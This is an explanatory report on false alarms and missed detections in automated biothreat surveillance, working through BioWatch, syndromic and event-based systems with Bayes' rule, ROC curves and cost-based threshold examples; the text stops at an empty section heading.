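# False alarms and missed signals in automated biothreat surveillance

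## How biosurveillance works and how its errors are counted

Biosurveillance means collecting and interpreting data on disease or pathogens to give early warning. Health departments have long done this by looking for clusters in the diagnoses that doctors and laboratories report. Automated systems are designed to give warning before diagnosis, and they fall into three types based on the data they use. Environmental surveillance tests air, wastewater or surfaces for the genetic material of pathogens. Syndromic surveillance tracks counts of symptoms or complaints, such as emergency visits for fever, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. Event-based surveillance searches news, social media and informal reports for signs of outbreaks.

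The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five, shaped much of the present American system. *Biosurveillance: A Review and Update* (2012) notes that doctors working with laboratory technicians identified those cases, and no surveillance system did. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responded with BioWatch, a network of air samplers. According to *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), DHS had the first samplers running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement in 2003. Symptom counting is slightly older. ESSENCE, the most widely used American software for it, grew out of an Army project and a Johns Hopkins project, whose teams joined forces before 1 January 2000 because they thought bioterrorists might strike around that date. After the attacks of September 2001, the system spread to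 health departments and military clinics.

### Environmental surveillance: from an air filter to a declared result

A BioWatch sampler draws air through a filter for 24 hours. A worker then replaces the filter and takes the used one to a local laboratory, according to DHS's funding notice *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*. DHS's fact sheet *BioWatch* (2026) reports that the programme handles about 235,000 filter samples a year in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Laboratory staff move the trapped particles into liquid, extract the DNA and test it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR).

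PCR copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to measure. In each cycle, heat separates the two strands of each DNA molecule. Short synthetic pieces of DNA, made to match the ends of the chosen stretch, then stick wherever the sequence fits, and an enzyme extends them to build a new partner for each strand. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so *n* cycles turn one copy into as many as 2ⁿ, or about a thousand after 10 cycles and a billion after 30. If the chosen stretch is missing from the sample, there should be nothing to copy.

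The instrument measures the copied DNA while the cycles run. A sample that starts with a lot of the target becomes measurable early, and one that starts with a tenth as much needs a little over three more cycles (2 to the power 3.3 is about 10). The laboratory sets a cutoff, the number of cycles after which it calls a sample negative. The cutoff works as an alarm threshold, the value above which a system raises an alarm, because allowing more cycles means accepting a smaller amount of DNA as a positive. A higher cutoff therefore finds more real targets, but it also produces more false positives, as GAO explains, because PCR sometimes copies DNA that does not belong to the target.

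BioWatch laboratories begin with one PCR test for each threat agent. If a test is positive, they run several more for other stretches of that agent's DNA. If those are also positive, the laboratory declares a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR) and notifies DHS. Officials then hold local and federal calls, and a local committee of health officials and first responders works out with DHS whether the result points to a danger and what to do. A BAR means that an agent's genetic material is on a filter. DHS warns in the fact sheet that a BAR does not mean an attack has happened or that the public is at risk. Investigators linked none of the 149 BARs from 2003 through 2014 to an attack.

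### Syndromic surveillance: from a complaint to an alert

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, staff type in the patient's stated reason for coming as free text, called the chief complaint. The hospital removes identifying details and sends the complaint, with diagnosis codes, patient characteristics and location, to a state or local health department or a data-sharing organisation. These pass the data on to a platform run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a process that is described in CDC's *NSSP and Health Care Providers*. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, more than 7,500 facilities take part, including 85% of US emergency departments, and the data are ready for analysis within 24 hours of a visit.

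*Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* (Burkom, Loschen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the ESSENCE program cleans up abbreviations and some misspellings in complaints, then sorts them by weighted keywords. For example, "nausea" or "vomiting" puts a record in the gastrointestinal group. Each day, statistical algorithms flag groups with unusually high counts. If a county normally sees about 40 fever visits on a weekday in March, a count of 70 would raise an alert but a count of 43 would not.

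A health department may monitor many syndromes across many districts and age groups, and each combination is a separate test. If 1,000 such series each had a 1% chance of a false alert on a day without an outbreak, staff would see about ten false alerts that day. ESSENCE therefore has a summary method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false.

An epidemiologist reviews the remaining alerts, usually checking for data errors, the kinds of patients behind the number, and any similar rise in other data. Burkom and colleagues write that successful users do not base a public health response on algorithm alerts alone and value the methods more for other tasks, such as tracking a known outbreak.

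### Event-based surveillance: from an article to an event

The main international tool of the third family is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which the World Health Organization (WHO) developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It collects items from around 15,000 public sources, including news sites, social media and scientific papers. Software tags each item using more than 600 categories, such as diseases and public health measures, and extracts the places it mentions, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*. EIOS has no single numerical threshold. Users choose filters, and a narrow filter has much the same effect as a high threshold.

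At the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, a team uses these filters to look for events abroad that could affect Germany. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (2026) describes how the staff detect and verify an event, assess it and pass on what they find. South Korea's disease control agency also screens EIOS articles, and *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first months with the system. Both agencies treat an article as a lead, and recognize an event only once a person has judged that the report describes something real and relevant.

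### What is automated and what is not

Computers do most of the gathering and sorting in syndromic and event-based surveillance. EIOS uses machine learning and language processing for both, according to *Building the future of public health intelligence* (2025), and WHO launched a new version of the system in October 2025. Air monitoring is much more manual. People change the filters, drive them to the laboratory, and cut and fold them to fit tubes. DHS spent years on a "laboratory in a box" that would automatically sample the air, run PCR every four to six hours and send out the result. It cancelled the purchase in April 2014, after testing ran into difficulties and DHS concluded from an analysis that the system offered too little advantage for the cost.

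The newest candidate for automation is analyzing metagenomic sequencing data. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for chosen targets, and the hard part is deciding which sequences matter. DHS asked industry in May 2026 how AI could improve biosurveillance and anomaly detection, and in September it opened a prize competition for detection algorithms (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). In November it named eight first-stage finalists, each receiving up to $10,000 (Newsroom America, 2026, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*). So DHS is still choosing among designs for this step.

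In all three families, people still decide whether to investigate and whether to respond, which takes time. Once data arrive automatically, the speed of detection depends largely on how long epidemiologists take to separate outbreaks from false alarms, according to *Visualization techniques and graphical user interfaces in syndromic surveillance systems*, the summary of a 2007 workshop.

### The measures

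Suppose a laboratory tries out a test on 1,000 samples, 20 of which contain the target. All the counts below are invented.

| | Target present | Target absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Test negative | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events, or of samples containing the target, that a system flags (18 of 20, or 90%, in the table). Specificity is the share of non-events, or of samples without the target, that it leaves unflagged (931 of 980, or 95%). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real. It is only 18 of 67 here, about 27%, even though the test is right about most samples of both kinds. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table, but positive predictive value is calculated from a row, so it changes with the number of samples that contain the target.

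The limit of detection is the smallest amount of a target that a test detects with a stated reliability, such as 95 times out of 100. Scientists also call a test "sensitive" when this limit is low. This differs from the 90% above, because a test with a high limit could still detect 90% of the positive samples in a trial if they all contained large amounts of the target. GAO notes that "specific" can also refer to the ability to tell an agent from similar organisms.

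Timeliness is the time from the start of an event to the alarm, and the figure depends heavily on when the count begins and ends. GAO puts BioWatch's time at up to 36 hours, with as many as 24 for sampling, 4 for transport and 8 in the laboratory. The 2026 DHS fact sheet gives 8 to 12 hours. This is shorter mainly because DHS counts from the collection of the filter and leaves out the sampling time.

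### The CDC framework

A CDC working group tried to standardise such comparisons in 2004. In *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues ask evaluators to describe the system, measure how well it detects outbreaks, record the experience of using it, and then draw conclusions. Their timeline starts with exposure, followed by the first symptoms, the first behaviour that leaves a record (buying medicine, calling in sick, visiting a clinic), the capture and transfer of that record, the automated alert, the start of an investigation and the start of a public health intervention. A data source that picks up people earlier can lose that advantage if its files are transferred only once a week.

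When errors are counted by outbreak, sensitivity is the percentage of outbreaks in an area that the system detected. Measuring it requires a good independent source, because a system cannot list the outbreaks it missed. Deciding what counts as an outbreak also takes judgement. A statistical departure from the baseline is reason to investigate, but the local health authority decides when disease has changed enough to need attention.

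According to the framework by Buehler and colleagues, lowering the threshold improves sensitivity but reduces positive predictive value. To improve one without hurting the other, a health department has to add a type of data or use a better algorithm. Buehler and colleagues set no ideal balance between the two because the perceived threat and the staff available to investigate both change over time.

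Deliberate outbreaks are too rare to supply the counts, so the framework recommends using natural outbreaks, such as seasonal influenza or food poisoning, and simulated outbreaks added to real historical data. It also asks departments to record every alert and their response, how they found each known outbreak, and how many outbreaks they found late. Some officials value the reassurance of a system that raises no alerts. The framework treats this reassurance as justified only if the system has shown that it can detect outbreaks of the size and kind in question.

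### Four things people call a false alarm

A false alarm, in the broad sense, is an alarm with no threat behind it. The phrase covers four situations with different remedies.

The test may be wrong. *Perspective on Improving Environmental Monitoring of Biothreats* (Dunbar, Pillai and colleagues, 2018) notes that handling filters manually can contaminate one sample with another. PCR can also copy the wrong DNA. Hospital data can contain similar errors, such as a batch of duplicate records or a complaint assigned to the wrong syndrome group. Repeating the test or checking the raw records can expose these errors.

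A test can also work as designed and still be triggered by a near-neighbour, a harmless organism closely related to a dangerous one, because PCR detects a stretch of DNA that both may carry. Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common near-neighbours were. Testing for more stretches of DNA, or better-chosen ones, helps, but laboratories have to keep checking their tests against new strains and relatives as they appear.

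Samplers can also pick up dangerous organisms that occur naturally. The bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia live in American soil and water, and small numbers can get into the air. A test that finds them is correct, so a more accurate test would find them too. Dunbar and colleagues think these natural traces are unlikely to make anyone ill, since the areas with BioWatch samplers have reported no cases of the inhaled forms of either disease. To tell such a trace from an attack, officials need other facts, such as whether samplers elsewhere found the same organism and whether it is alive.

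Finally, a real rise in a count can have a harmless cause, such as a shop's discount on cold remedies or a change of season. The data and the arithmetic are both correct, and only information from outside the data stream, such as a call to the shop, explains the alert.

Published specificity figures are hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as a false positive. If an anthrax bacterium blows in from a field, a laboratory checking whether the organism is on the filter has a true positive, but a health department checking whether anyone has released it has a false alarm. CDC officials and others have called all the BARs through 2014 false positives. DHS, however, defines a detection by the presence of an agent's genetic material, so by its definition a natural trace is a correct result.

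### Four ways to miss

A missed signal is a real event that raised no alarm, or raised one too late or too weak for anyone to act on. In the simplest case, the system was not monitoring the right place. An air sampler tests only the air that reaches it, so, as GAO stresses, one detector's sensitivity does not determine the network's, which also depends on the number and placement of samplers and on the wind. Patients may go to a clinic that sends no data, and EIOS cannot pick up an outbreak that nobody writes about.

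In other cases the signal reaches the system but stays below the threshold. On a filter, the amount may be under the limit of detection or the result may fall past the cycle cutoff. In emergency-department data, there may be too few extra visits to stand out from ordinary variation. Buehler and colleagues say that syndromic surveillance for terrorism is not meant to catch single cases or small outbreaks, because the early symptoms of the diseases involved are common.

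An alarm can also be correct but late. If treatment works best before symptoms begin, an alert that arrives with the first wave of patients may add little to what their doctors already know. Evaluators who record only whether a system detected an outbreak will count this as a success. This is one reason the CDC framework includes the number of outbreaks found late in their course or in retrospect.

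The last way to miss an event is for people to ignore the alarm. The framework's list of harms for evaluators to look for includes a health department's failure to respond to a true event because false alarms had made it complacent or left it short of staff. This is usually called alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms after many have proved false. It means false alarms can lead to missed events, since a threshold low enough to catch nearly everything can produce so many alarms that staff stop following them up.

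## Theory: why most alarms for rare events are false

In the invented laboratory trial above, 2% of the samples contained the target, and about a quarter of the positives were real. Biological attacks are far rarer than the target was in that trial. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the share of alarms that are real for an event of any rarity. If the event is rare enough, nearly all alarms are false, even when the test is rarely wrong.

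### Bayes' rule

Let *p* be the base rate, the share of tests in which the target is really there. True alarms then make up *p* × sensitivity of all tests, and false alarms make up (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

PPV = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

For the laboratory trial, with *p* at 0.02, the predictive value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. If only one sample in 10,000 contained the target, the same test would have a predictive value of about 0.2%.

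When *p* is small, the odds that an alarm is real are about *p* multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). This fraction is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how much an alarm should change anyone's estimate of the odds, whatever the estimate was before.

### BioWatch as a worked example

BioWatch had about 600 air collectors when GAO audited it in 2015. If each produced one test a day from 2003 through 2014, the program ran roughly 2.6 million tests. It had 149 BARs in those years, none linked to an attack, which works out to about 6 false alarms per 100,000 tests, or a specificity near 99.994%.

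Suppose that an attack happens once in 20 years somewhere in the network and that BioWatch would catch 80% of attacks. Both figures are guesses. In 12 years the network should then raise 0.48 true alarms on average, against 149 false ones, so about 0.3% of alarms, or one in 310, would be real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single test. If the attack shows up at one collector on one day, the base rate is about one in 4.4 million tests. A positive test has a likelihood ratio of about 14,000, which is very strong evidence, but it raises the odds of an attack only to about one in 310.

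Planners could have predicted the number of false alarms from the start. *The BioWatch Program* (Shea and Lister, 2003), a report for Congress, stated that BASIS, the system from which the government adapted BioWatch, had a false positive rate below 0.005% per filter, which it called high specificity. With 219,000 filters a year, a rate of 0.005% would produce about 11 false alarms, and BioWatch averaged 12.4 a year.

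The inputs are rough. The network had fewer collectors before DHS added ten metropolitan areas in 2005. With an average of 300 collectors, the error rate per test would double to about 11 per 100,000, but the predictive value would stay the same because false alarms are counted directly. Sources disagree on the count, however. *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, put the number of BARs at "a few dozen", although GAO's yearly figures already added up to more than 80. The smaller number would still leave the predictive value below 1%. The predictive value depends more on the frequency of attacks, which is unknown.

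| Assumptions | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack in 20 years, 80% caught | 0.04 | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Same, but every attack caught | 0.05 | 12.4 | 0.4% |
| One attack in 5 years, 80% caught | 0.16 | 12.4 | 1.3% |
| One attack in 100 years, 80% caught | 0.008 | 12.4 | 0.06% |
| One attack in 20 years, false alarms as in 2007, the worst year | 0.04 | 31 | 0.1% |
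| One attack in 20 years, one false alarm a year | 0.04 | 1 | 4% |

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the false alarm rate and very little on sensitivity. For half of all alarms to be real under the first row's assumptions, the whole network could have only one false alarm in 25 years, or one in about 5.5 million tests.

The base rate also changes from day to day. On an ordinary day the assumed chance of an attack is one in 7,300. If police intelligence raised it to 1%, an alarm that day would have about a 19% chance of being real, even with the same samplers and laboratory. Officials therefore have good reason to ask law enforcement about threats as soon as they have a BAR. The Institute of Medicine committee wanted such intelligence to reach public health decision makers immediately.

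### More tests, more false alarms

In its cost analysis, GAO considered a hypothetical automated system that would run six to eight test cycles a day. At the same error rate per test, false alarms would rise from about 12 a year to between 75 and 99, and the predictive value would fall to about 0.05%. To keep false alarms at 12 a year, engineers would have to make each test six to eight times less prone to error. GAO reports that local health officials also worry about an increase in false alarms. The increase might be smaller in practice. A four-hour sample contains less air than a 24-hour one, so it may pick up less stray DNA. A harmless organism that stays over a city all day could also set off several cycles in a row, and officials would soon learn to treat those alarms as one episode.

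The same arithmetic applies to any mass screening programme. In *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors*, Kaplan, Patton and colleagues (2003) calculated the effects of testing every US blood donation for signs of an attack. Each year the programme would cost $139 million, at $10 a test, and produce 1,390 false positives even with a specificity of 99.99%. Victims would probably have symptoms before the screening detected the attack.

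### False alarms in symptom counts

Syndromic systems have much lower specificity than a confirmed PCR result. An algorithm with a specificity of 97% per day raises about 11 false alarms a year (0.03 × 365) on each data stream, meaning one daily count such as fever visits in one county. A department that follows ten streams can expect about 110 a year. If a stream has one outbreak worth finding each year and the algorithm catches 80% of them, about 7% of its alarms are real.

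*Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* reports real figures of this size from Peruvian navy sites. At one site with a single true outbreak between 2009 and 2011, the algorithms averaged 100% sensitivity, 97.4% specificity and a positive predictive value of 20%. Those figures are consistent with four false alarms and one true alarm in about 156 weeks. At another site, specificity was 99.4%, which is consistent with one false alarm, and the predictive value was 50%. These predictive values are this high because an outbreak at a given site is much more common than an attack.

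Stoto (2005), in *Syndromic Surveillance* (Issues in Science and Technology), considered false alarms nationwide. If each of about 3,000 American counties ran one system that gave a false alarm once in a thousand days, three counties would have a false alarm on an average day.

An average specificity can also mislead. Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues (2007), in *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks*, applied five standard algorithms to 12 years of respiratory visits at a children's hospital. Specificity almost always varied with the weekday, the month and the year. If an algorithm averages 97% but runs at 99% in summer and 93% in winter (invented figures), a normal winter day is seven times as likely to set off a false alarm as a normal summer day. A winter alarm is then much weaker evidence of an outbreak than a summer alarm, but staff who know only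 the average cannot tell that. Wieland and colleagues removed much of the variation in specificity by modelling the spread of the counts on each kind of day as well as their expected level.

### The ROC curve

Each alarm threshold has a sensitivity and a false alarm rate (1 − specificity). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these values for all thresholds, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. In a hypothetical county, fever visits average 40 a day with a standard deviation of 7, and an outbreak adds 14 visits. If the counts follow a bell curve, three possible thresholds give the following values.

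| Alarm if visits exceed | Outbreak days flagged | Normal days flagged | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 84% | 16% | 58 |
| 54 | 50% | 2.3% | 8 |
| 61 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

Changing the threshold only moves the county along its curve. Better data or a better algorithm, as the CDC framework calls for, would move the whole curve towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is high and false alarms are few. An algorithm that guessed at random would produce a diagonal line. Evaluators often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect system and about 0.92 here. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen outbreak day has a higher count than a randomly chosen normal day.

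For rare events, the area under the ROC curve is a poor guide, because much of it comes from false alarm rates that no health department would tolerate. Only the far left of the curve matters, where false alarm rates are low, and two systems with equal areas can differ a great deal there.

A curve also applies to only one kind of outbreak and one background. In a simulation he presented in 2002, Stoto added 18 cases over three days to a hospital's counts of flu-like illness. Outside the flu season, four algorithms had a nearly 100% chance of detecting the outbreak by the third day. During the flu season, when the threshold has to be higher to keep flu itself from triggering the alarm, the chance fell to between 3% and 19%.

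### Timeliness as a third term

Surveillance differs from most medical testing because the evidence keeps growing, so someone who waits will usually see more cases and can be more certain. Stoto argues that this makes the trade-off three-way. A department can reduce false alarms only by giving up some sensitivity, some timeliness or both.

In the fever example, the county can detect smaller outbreaks by adding up several days of counts. Suppose an outbreak adds only 7 visits a day. If the threshold is two standard deviations above normal, a single day's count has a 16% chance of setting off the alarm. Over seven days, the excess grows to 49 visits, while the standard deviation of the total grows only by the square root of seven, to about 18.5, if the days vary independently. A threshold two standard deviations above the normal weekly total then catches the outbreak 74% of the time. The county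 would also run 52 tests a year instead of 365, which cuts false alarms from about eight a year to about one. However, it could learn of the outbreak up to a week late.

Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues quantified all three terms in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (2006). They added simulated outbreaks of three sizes to real records of clinic visits in Virginia and ran the same algorithm at a lower and a higher threshold.

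| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90% | 97.5% |
| False alarms | one every 10 days | one every 40 days |
| Outbreaks detected | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Average time to alarm | 3.1–3.6 days | 4.3–5.1 days |

The higher threshold removed three quarters of the false alarms but delayed detection by more than a day. Departments sometimes accept a similar delay to avoid false alarms without changing any setting. According to Buckeridge and colleagues, some routinely wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which could eliminate the entire head start.

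Stoto sees no general way to avoid the trade-off, since a method that helps in one respect hurts in another. An algorithm that watches for a rare combination of symptoms, such as fever with rash, produces few false alarms because few patients have both, but it detects only diseases that cause both. Pooling data from a city's hospitals helps if cases appear at all of them but hurts if they all appear at one. To do better, a department would need to know in advance what kind of outbreak to expect. A 2017 comparison of many algorithms, *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, likewise found none that performed well enough for a large surveillance system.

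### Setting a threshold from costs

Each point on the ROC curve is a possible alarm threshold, and the best one depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that responding to a real alarm would prevent, and *C* the loss from responding to a false one. A response is worthwhile when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*. If we assume that BioWatch has one real alarm for every 310 false ones, *L* must be more than 310 times *C*.

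For a biological attack, *L* could be that large. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* models an anthrax attack and estimates that detection on the eighth day instead of the ninth would save several billion dollars. If the saving is roughly $3 billion, a one in 310 chance of detecting the attack a day earlier justifies spending nearly $10 million on each alarm. The model's cost of a false alarm includes unnecessary antibiotics and their side effects but not the loss of public trust, a common concern among public health officials according to the report of a 2013 National Academies workshop that GAO cites.

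A department can use the same reasoning to set the threshold. Lowering it raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Each unit of added sensitivity prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and each unit added to the false-alarm rate creates an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the department should keep lowering the threshold as long as the slope of the ROC curve is steeper than (1 − *p*)*C* / *pL*. In the fever example, suppose that one day in 1,000 is an outbreak day and that missing an outbreak is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even slope is then about 10. Lowering the threshold from 61 visits to 54 adds 34 points of sensitivity and about 2 points of false alarms, a slope of 16, so the change is worthwhile. Lowering it again to 47 adds another 34 points of sensitivity but nearly 14 points of false alarms, and the slope of 2.5 is too shallow to justify that. If a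 miss were 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even slope would be about 2 and the lowest threshold would be the best of the three.

Users with different costs should therefore choose different thresholds for the same detector. Shea and Lister note that soldiers can accept more false alarms than civilians, because they have masks and suits at hand and are trained to use them. A city that hands out antibiotics or closes an airport has a much higher *C*. At a later National Academies workshop, *Strategies for Effective Improvements to the BioWatch System* (2018), one speaker said there was "little tolerance for false positives in the operating world".

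These calculations need measured error rates, and buyers often lack them. The review *Evaluating Detection and Diagnostic Decision Support Systems for Bioterrorism Response* covers 78 systems, only four of which had published figures for both sensitivity and specificity.

### When a second test helps

A second test can greatly raise the predictive value if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Suppose officials follow up each BAR with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90, so a positive result turns odds of 1 to 310 into 90 to 310, and the chance of an attack rises from 0.3% to about 22%. A third such independent test would raise it to 96%. Each added test lowers sensitivity, because a real attack has to test positive every time. After the second test, the network would catch 72% of attacks instead of 80%.

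The gain from a second test almost disappears if both tests make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose 90% of the false alarms come from a near-neighbour, and the second test also reacts to it nine times out of ten. The likelihood ratio drops from 90 to about 1.1, and the chance of an attack stays below 0.4%. Repeating the test more carefully would not help, because the near-neighbour's DNA is on the filter.

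BioWatch already tests samples in two stages, and the 149 BARs are the false alarms that passed both. The two stages test for different stretches of DNA, but GAO reports that most of the BARs came from a harmless relative of one target organism. Dunbar and colleagues explain that tests may be unable to tell such relatives from the target, so officials need other data to rule out an attack.

More useful evidence comes from a source that the same harmless cause would not affect, such as reports of human illness. After Houston's samplers gave positive results on three consecutive days in October 2003, local and state agencies watched for sick people and took more environmental samples. Growing the organism in a laboratory would also help, but Shea and Lister point out that hours of airflow can dry out and kill organisms on a filter. A failed culture is therefore weak evidence that the alarm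 was false.

Signals in symptom data can share a cause too. A cold spell can raise both fever visits and sales of cold medicine, so a rise in both is weaker evidence of an outbreak than two independent signals would be. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, syndromic systems around Washington raised alarms because worried people filled the emergency rooms, although only five people in the area were known to have fallen ill from exposure. Because the news caused those visits, the same rise at several hospitals was not independent evidence of an outbreak.

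### What a record without attacks can show

If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It has 95% confidence because an event with a rate of 3/*n* would fail to occur in *n* trials only about 5% of the time. None of the 149 BARs came from an attack, so the true predictive value in those years was probably below 3/149, or 2%. This estimate does not require assuming how often attacks happen.

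The rule also limits what recent data can show about false alarms. GAO's yearly counts show no BARs in 2013 or 2014, after DHS had changed its tests. At the earlier average of 12 a year, two years without one would be almost impossible by chance, so something had changed. But GAO did not analyse how much of the drop came from the new tests, and it noted large unexplained swings in earlier years. By the rule, two years without a false alarm imply a rate below about 1.5 a year. Assuming one attack in 20 years and 80% sensitivity, the predictive value would then be at least 2.6%. It would be 29% if the true rate were one false alarm in ten years, and two years of data are too few to tell these rates apart.

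Proving a very low false positive rate before deployment is even harder. To show that a detector gives fewer than one false positive per million tests, a laboratory would have to run three million tests without a false positive, more than BioWatch ran in its first 12 years. The Institute of Medicine committee criticised DHS for setting the false positive requirement of its planned automated detector as a power of ten without specifying a period of operation. The committee wrote that testing the requirement would be an "enormous" hurdle under any interpretation.

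A record without attacks provides no direct measure of a network's sensitivity, because a perfect network and one without power would both have detected zero attacks out of zero. Wieland and colleagues point out that, more generally, evaluators cannot measure sensitivity on days without outbreaks, since it depends on the size and duration of the outbreak. The BARs show that samplers and laboratories can pick up some bacterial DNA from city air, but not how often the air from an attack would reach a sampler.

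Not knowing a network's sensitivity matters most when officials want reassurance. Suppose intelligence analysts put the chance of an attack at 10% and the samplers raise no alarm. The chance falls to about 2% if the network catches 80% of attacks, but only to about 8% if it catches 20%. Without a measured sensitivity, officials cannot know which figure applies.

### If checking an alarm is cheap

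A system with a low predictive value can still be useful. Most smoke detector alarms come from cooking, but people keep the detectors because checking the kitchen is easy. Buckeridge and colleagues similarly accept that a department may reasonably tolerate more false alarms if staff can rule them out with little effort. Syndromic surveillance can come close to meeting that condition. According to Stoto, New York City estimated that its system cost $150,000 a year to run, including routine follow-up of alarms. For BioWatch, 12 false alarms a year across 30 metropolitan areas is one per area every two and a half years, which also seems like a small burden.

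The argument holds only if a check is quick and conclusive as well as cheap. A telephone call can often explain a jump in fever visits. For a BAR, the Institute of Medicine committee estimated that further environmental samples and health data may take one to two days to arrive, while a city may have to give preventive drugs to as many as several million people within two to three days. Checking can therefore use up most of the time that the early alarm was meant to gain. Some officials told the committee that they would probably not hand out drugs based on a BAR alone and would wait for the first patients. Waiting is sensible at odds of 1 in 310, but it gives up the warning that BioWatch exists to provide.

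Opinions also differ on how much false alarms cost. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *Saving Sisyphus* (2021), called federal and local responses to BioWatch's false positives expensive and thought it unreasonable to make localities keep responding to them. False alarms may also cause alarm fatigue. The argument that false alarms are acceptable because they are cheap to check is therefore strongest for alarms that only start an inquiry, and much weaker for those that would have to trigger mass treatment before anyone has fallen ill.

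## Controlled tests and computer models of air detectors

The worked example above assumed that BioWatch would catch 80% of attacks. That number was a guess, and operating data cannot refine it because there has been no known attack. The alternative is to test the equipment under controlled conditions and simulate what the tests do not cover. DHS has paid for both, but GAO found in 2015 that the results did not show which attacks the network could detect.

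### Component, detector and array

GAO describes three levels at which engineers can assess an air-monitoring system. A component is one part of the process, such as the collector, the filter wash, the DNA extraction or the PCR test. A detector, in GAO's usage, is one collector plus all the laboratory work on its filter. An array is a set of detectors in different places, such as those in one city.

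Engineers usually measure the efficiency of a component, such as the percentage of particles that a collector traps and keeps intact. For a detector, they measure the limit of detection and the probability of detection, which is the chance that the detector registers an agent at a given concentration in the air beside it. For an array of detectors, they want to know the probability of detecting an attack of a given type and size.

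Losses compound from step to step. Suppose a collector keeps half the particles that enter it, the wash recovers half of those, and the extraction step yields 40% of their DNA (all invented figures). Only 10% of the original DNA then reaches the PCR test, so the whole detector needs ten times as much material as the PCR test alone. Such a calculation is only a rough guide, because an expert told GAO that components may behave differently in combination and that parts of a sample can be lost between steps.

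Nobody can test an array with real agents, because that would mean releasing them over a city. Testers could in principle expose a single detector to live agents in a sealed chamber, but in 2015 officials at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, told GAO that no chamber could hold a BioWatch collector and the test equipment while containing the agents safely. Testers therefore use simulants, which are harmless materials that share some physical or biological properties with an agent. A simulant can be a killed form of the agent or a related organism, live or dead.

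### Four tests of the current system

DHS put BioWatch into service before it had done much testing. A National Academies committee that reviewed the programme in 2011 asked for performance data on the devices and learned that some of it did not exist. DHS later relied on four key tests, which GAO reviewed.

| Tester and year | What it tested | Stand-in material | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Sensitivity of the whole detector, in a chamber | Killed versions of four of the five agents | Chamber air differs from city air; no test of decay on the filter over 24 hours |
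| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Efficiency of the filter wash and DNA extraction | Killed versions of four of the five agents | Hard to extend to the whole detector |
| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2010 | Efficiency of the collector and filter wash, in a chamber | A harmless bacterium that stands in for anthrax, and synthetic particles | Simulant for only one agent; hard to extend to the whole detector |
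| Los Alamos National Laboratory, several years | Sensitivity and specificity of the PCR tests, without any aerosol | Purified DNA, cloned DNA fragments and DNA from near-neighbours | Covers only the organisms and substances on the test panel |

Only the Dugway test of the whole detector produced a limit of detection for the complete chain. Its chamber contained none of the smoke, dust and exhaust that can interfere with PCR, so the system probably performs worse in use than the result suggests. Killed agents could bias a result in either direction, because they may not behave like live ones on a filter or in the wash.

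The testers tried to reduce these uncertainties. Dugway compared live and killed agents directly, but could do so only for the PCR step. Edgewood varied temperature and humidity but tried few combinations, and it was mainly testing candidates for a future system, with the current collector included for comparison. Los Alamos tried the PCR tests on a standard panel of environmental organisms and substances, which cannot represent everything in the air of 30 metropolitan areas.

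A National Academies committee had proposed a more systematic method in 2004. Testers would challenge both components and whole detectors, first in chambers and then in realistic surroundings, changing some factors while holding others constant. The committee favoured killed strains of the agents' close relatives as simulants because testers can use them more freely outdoors. Testers could then use laboratory results to estimate a detector's outdoor sensitivity to the live agent. If a detector needed twice as much of the killed relative as of the live agent in the laboratory, its outdoor limit of detection for the relative would imply a limit half as high for the agent. DHS officials told GAO that they had based their approach on this framework, but the Dugway sensitivity test used neither killed relatives nor the pollutants a detector would encounter in use.

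### Outdoor releases and spiked filters

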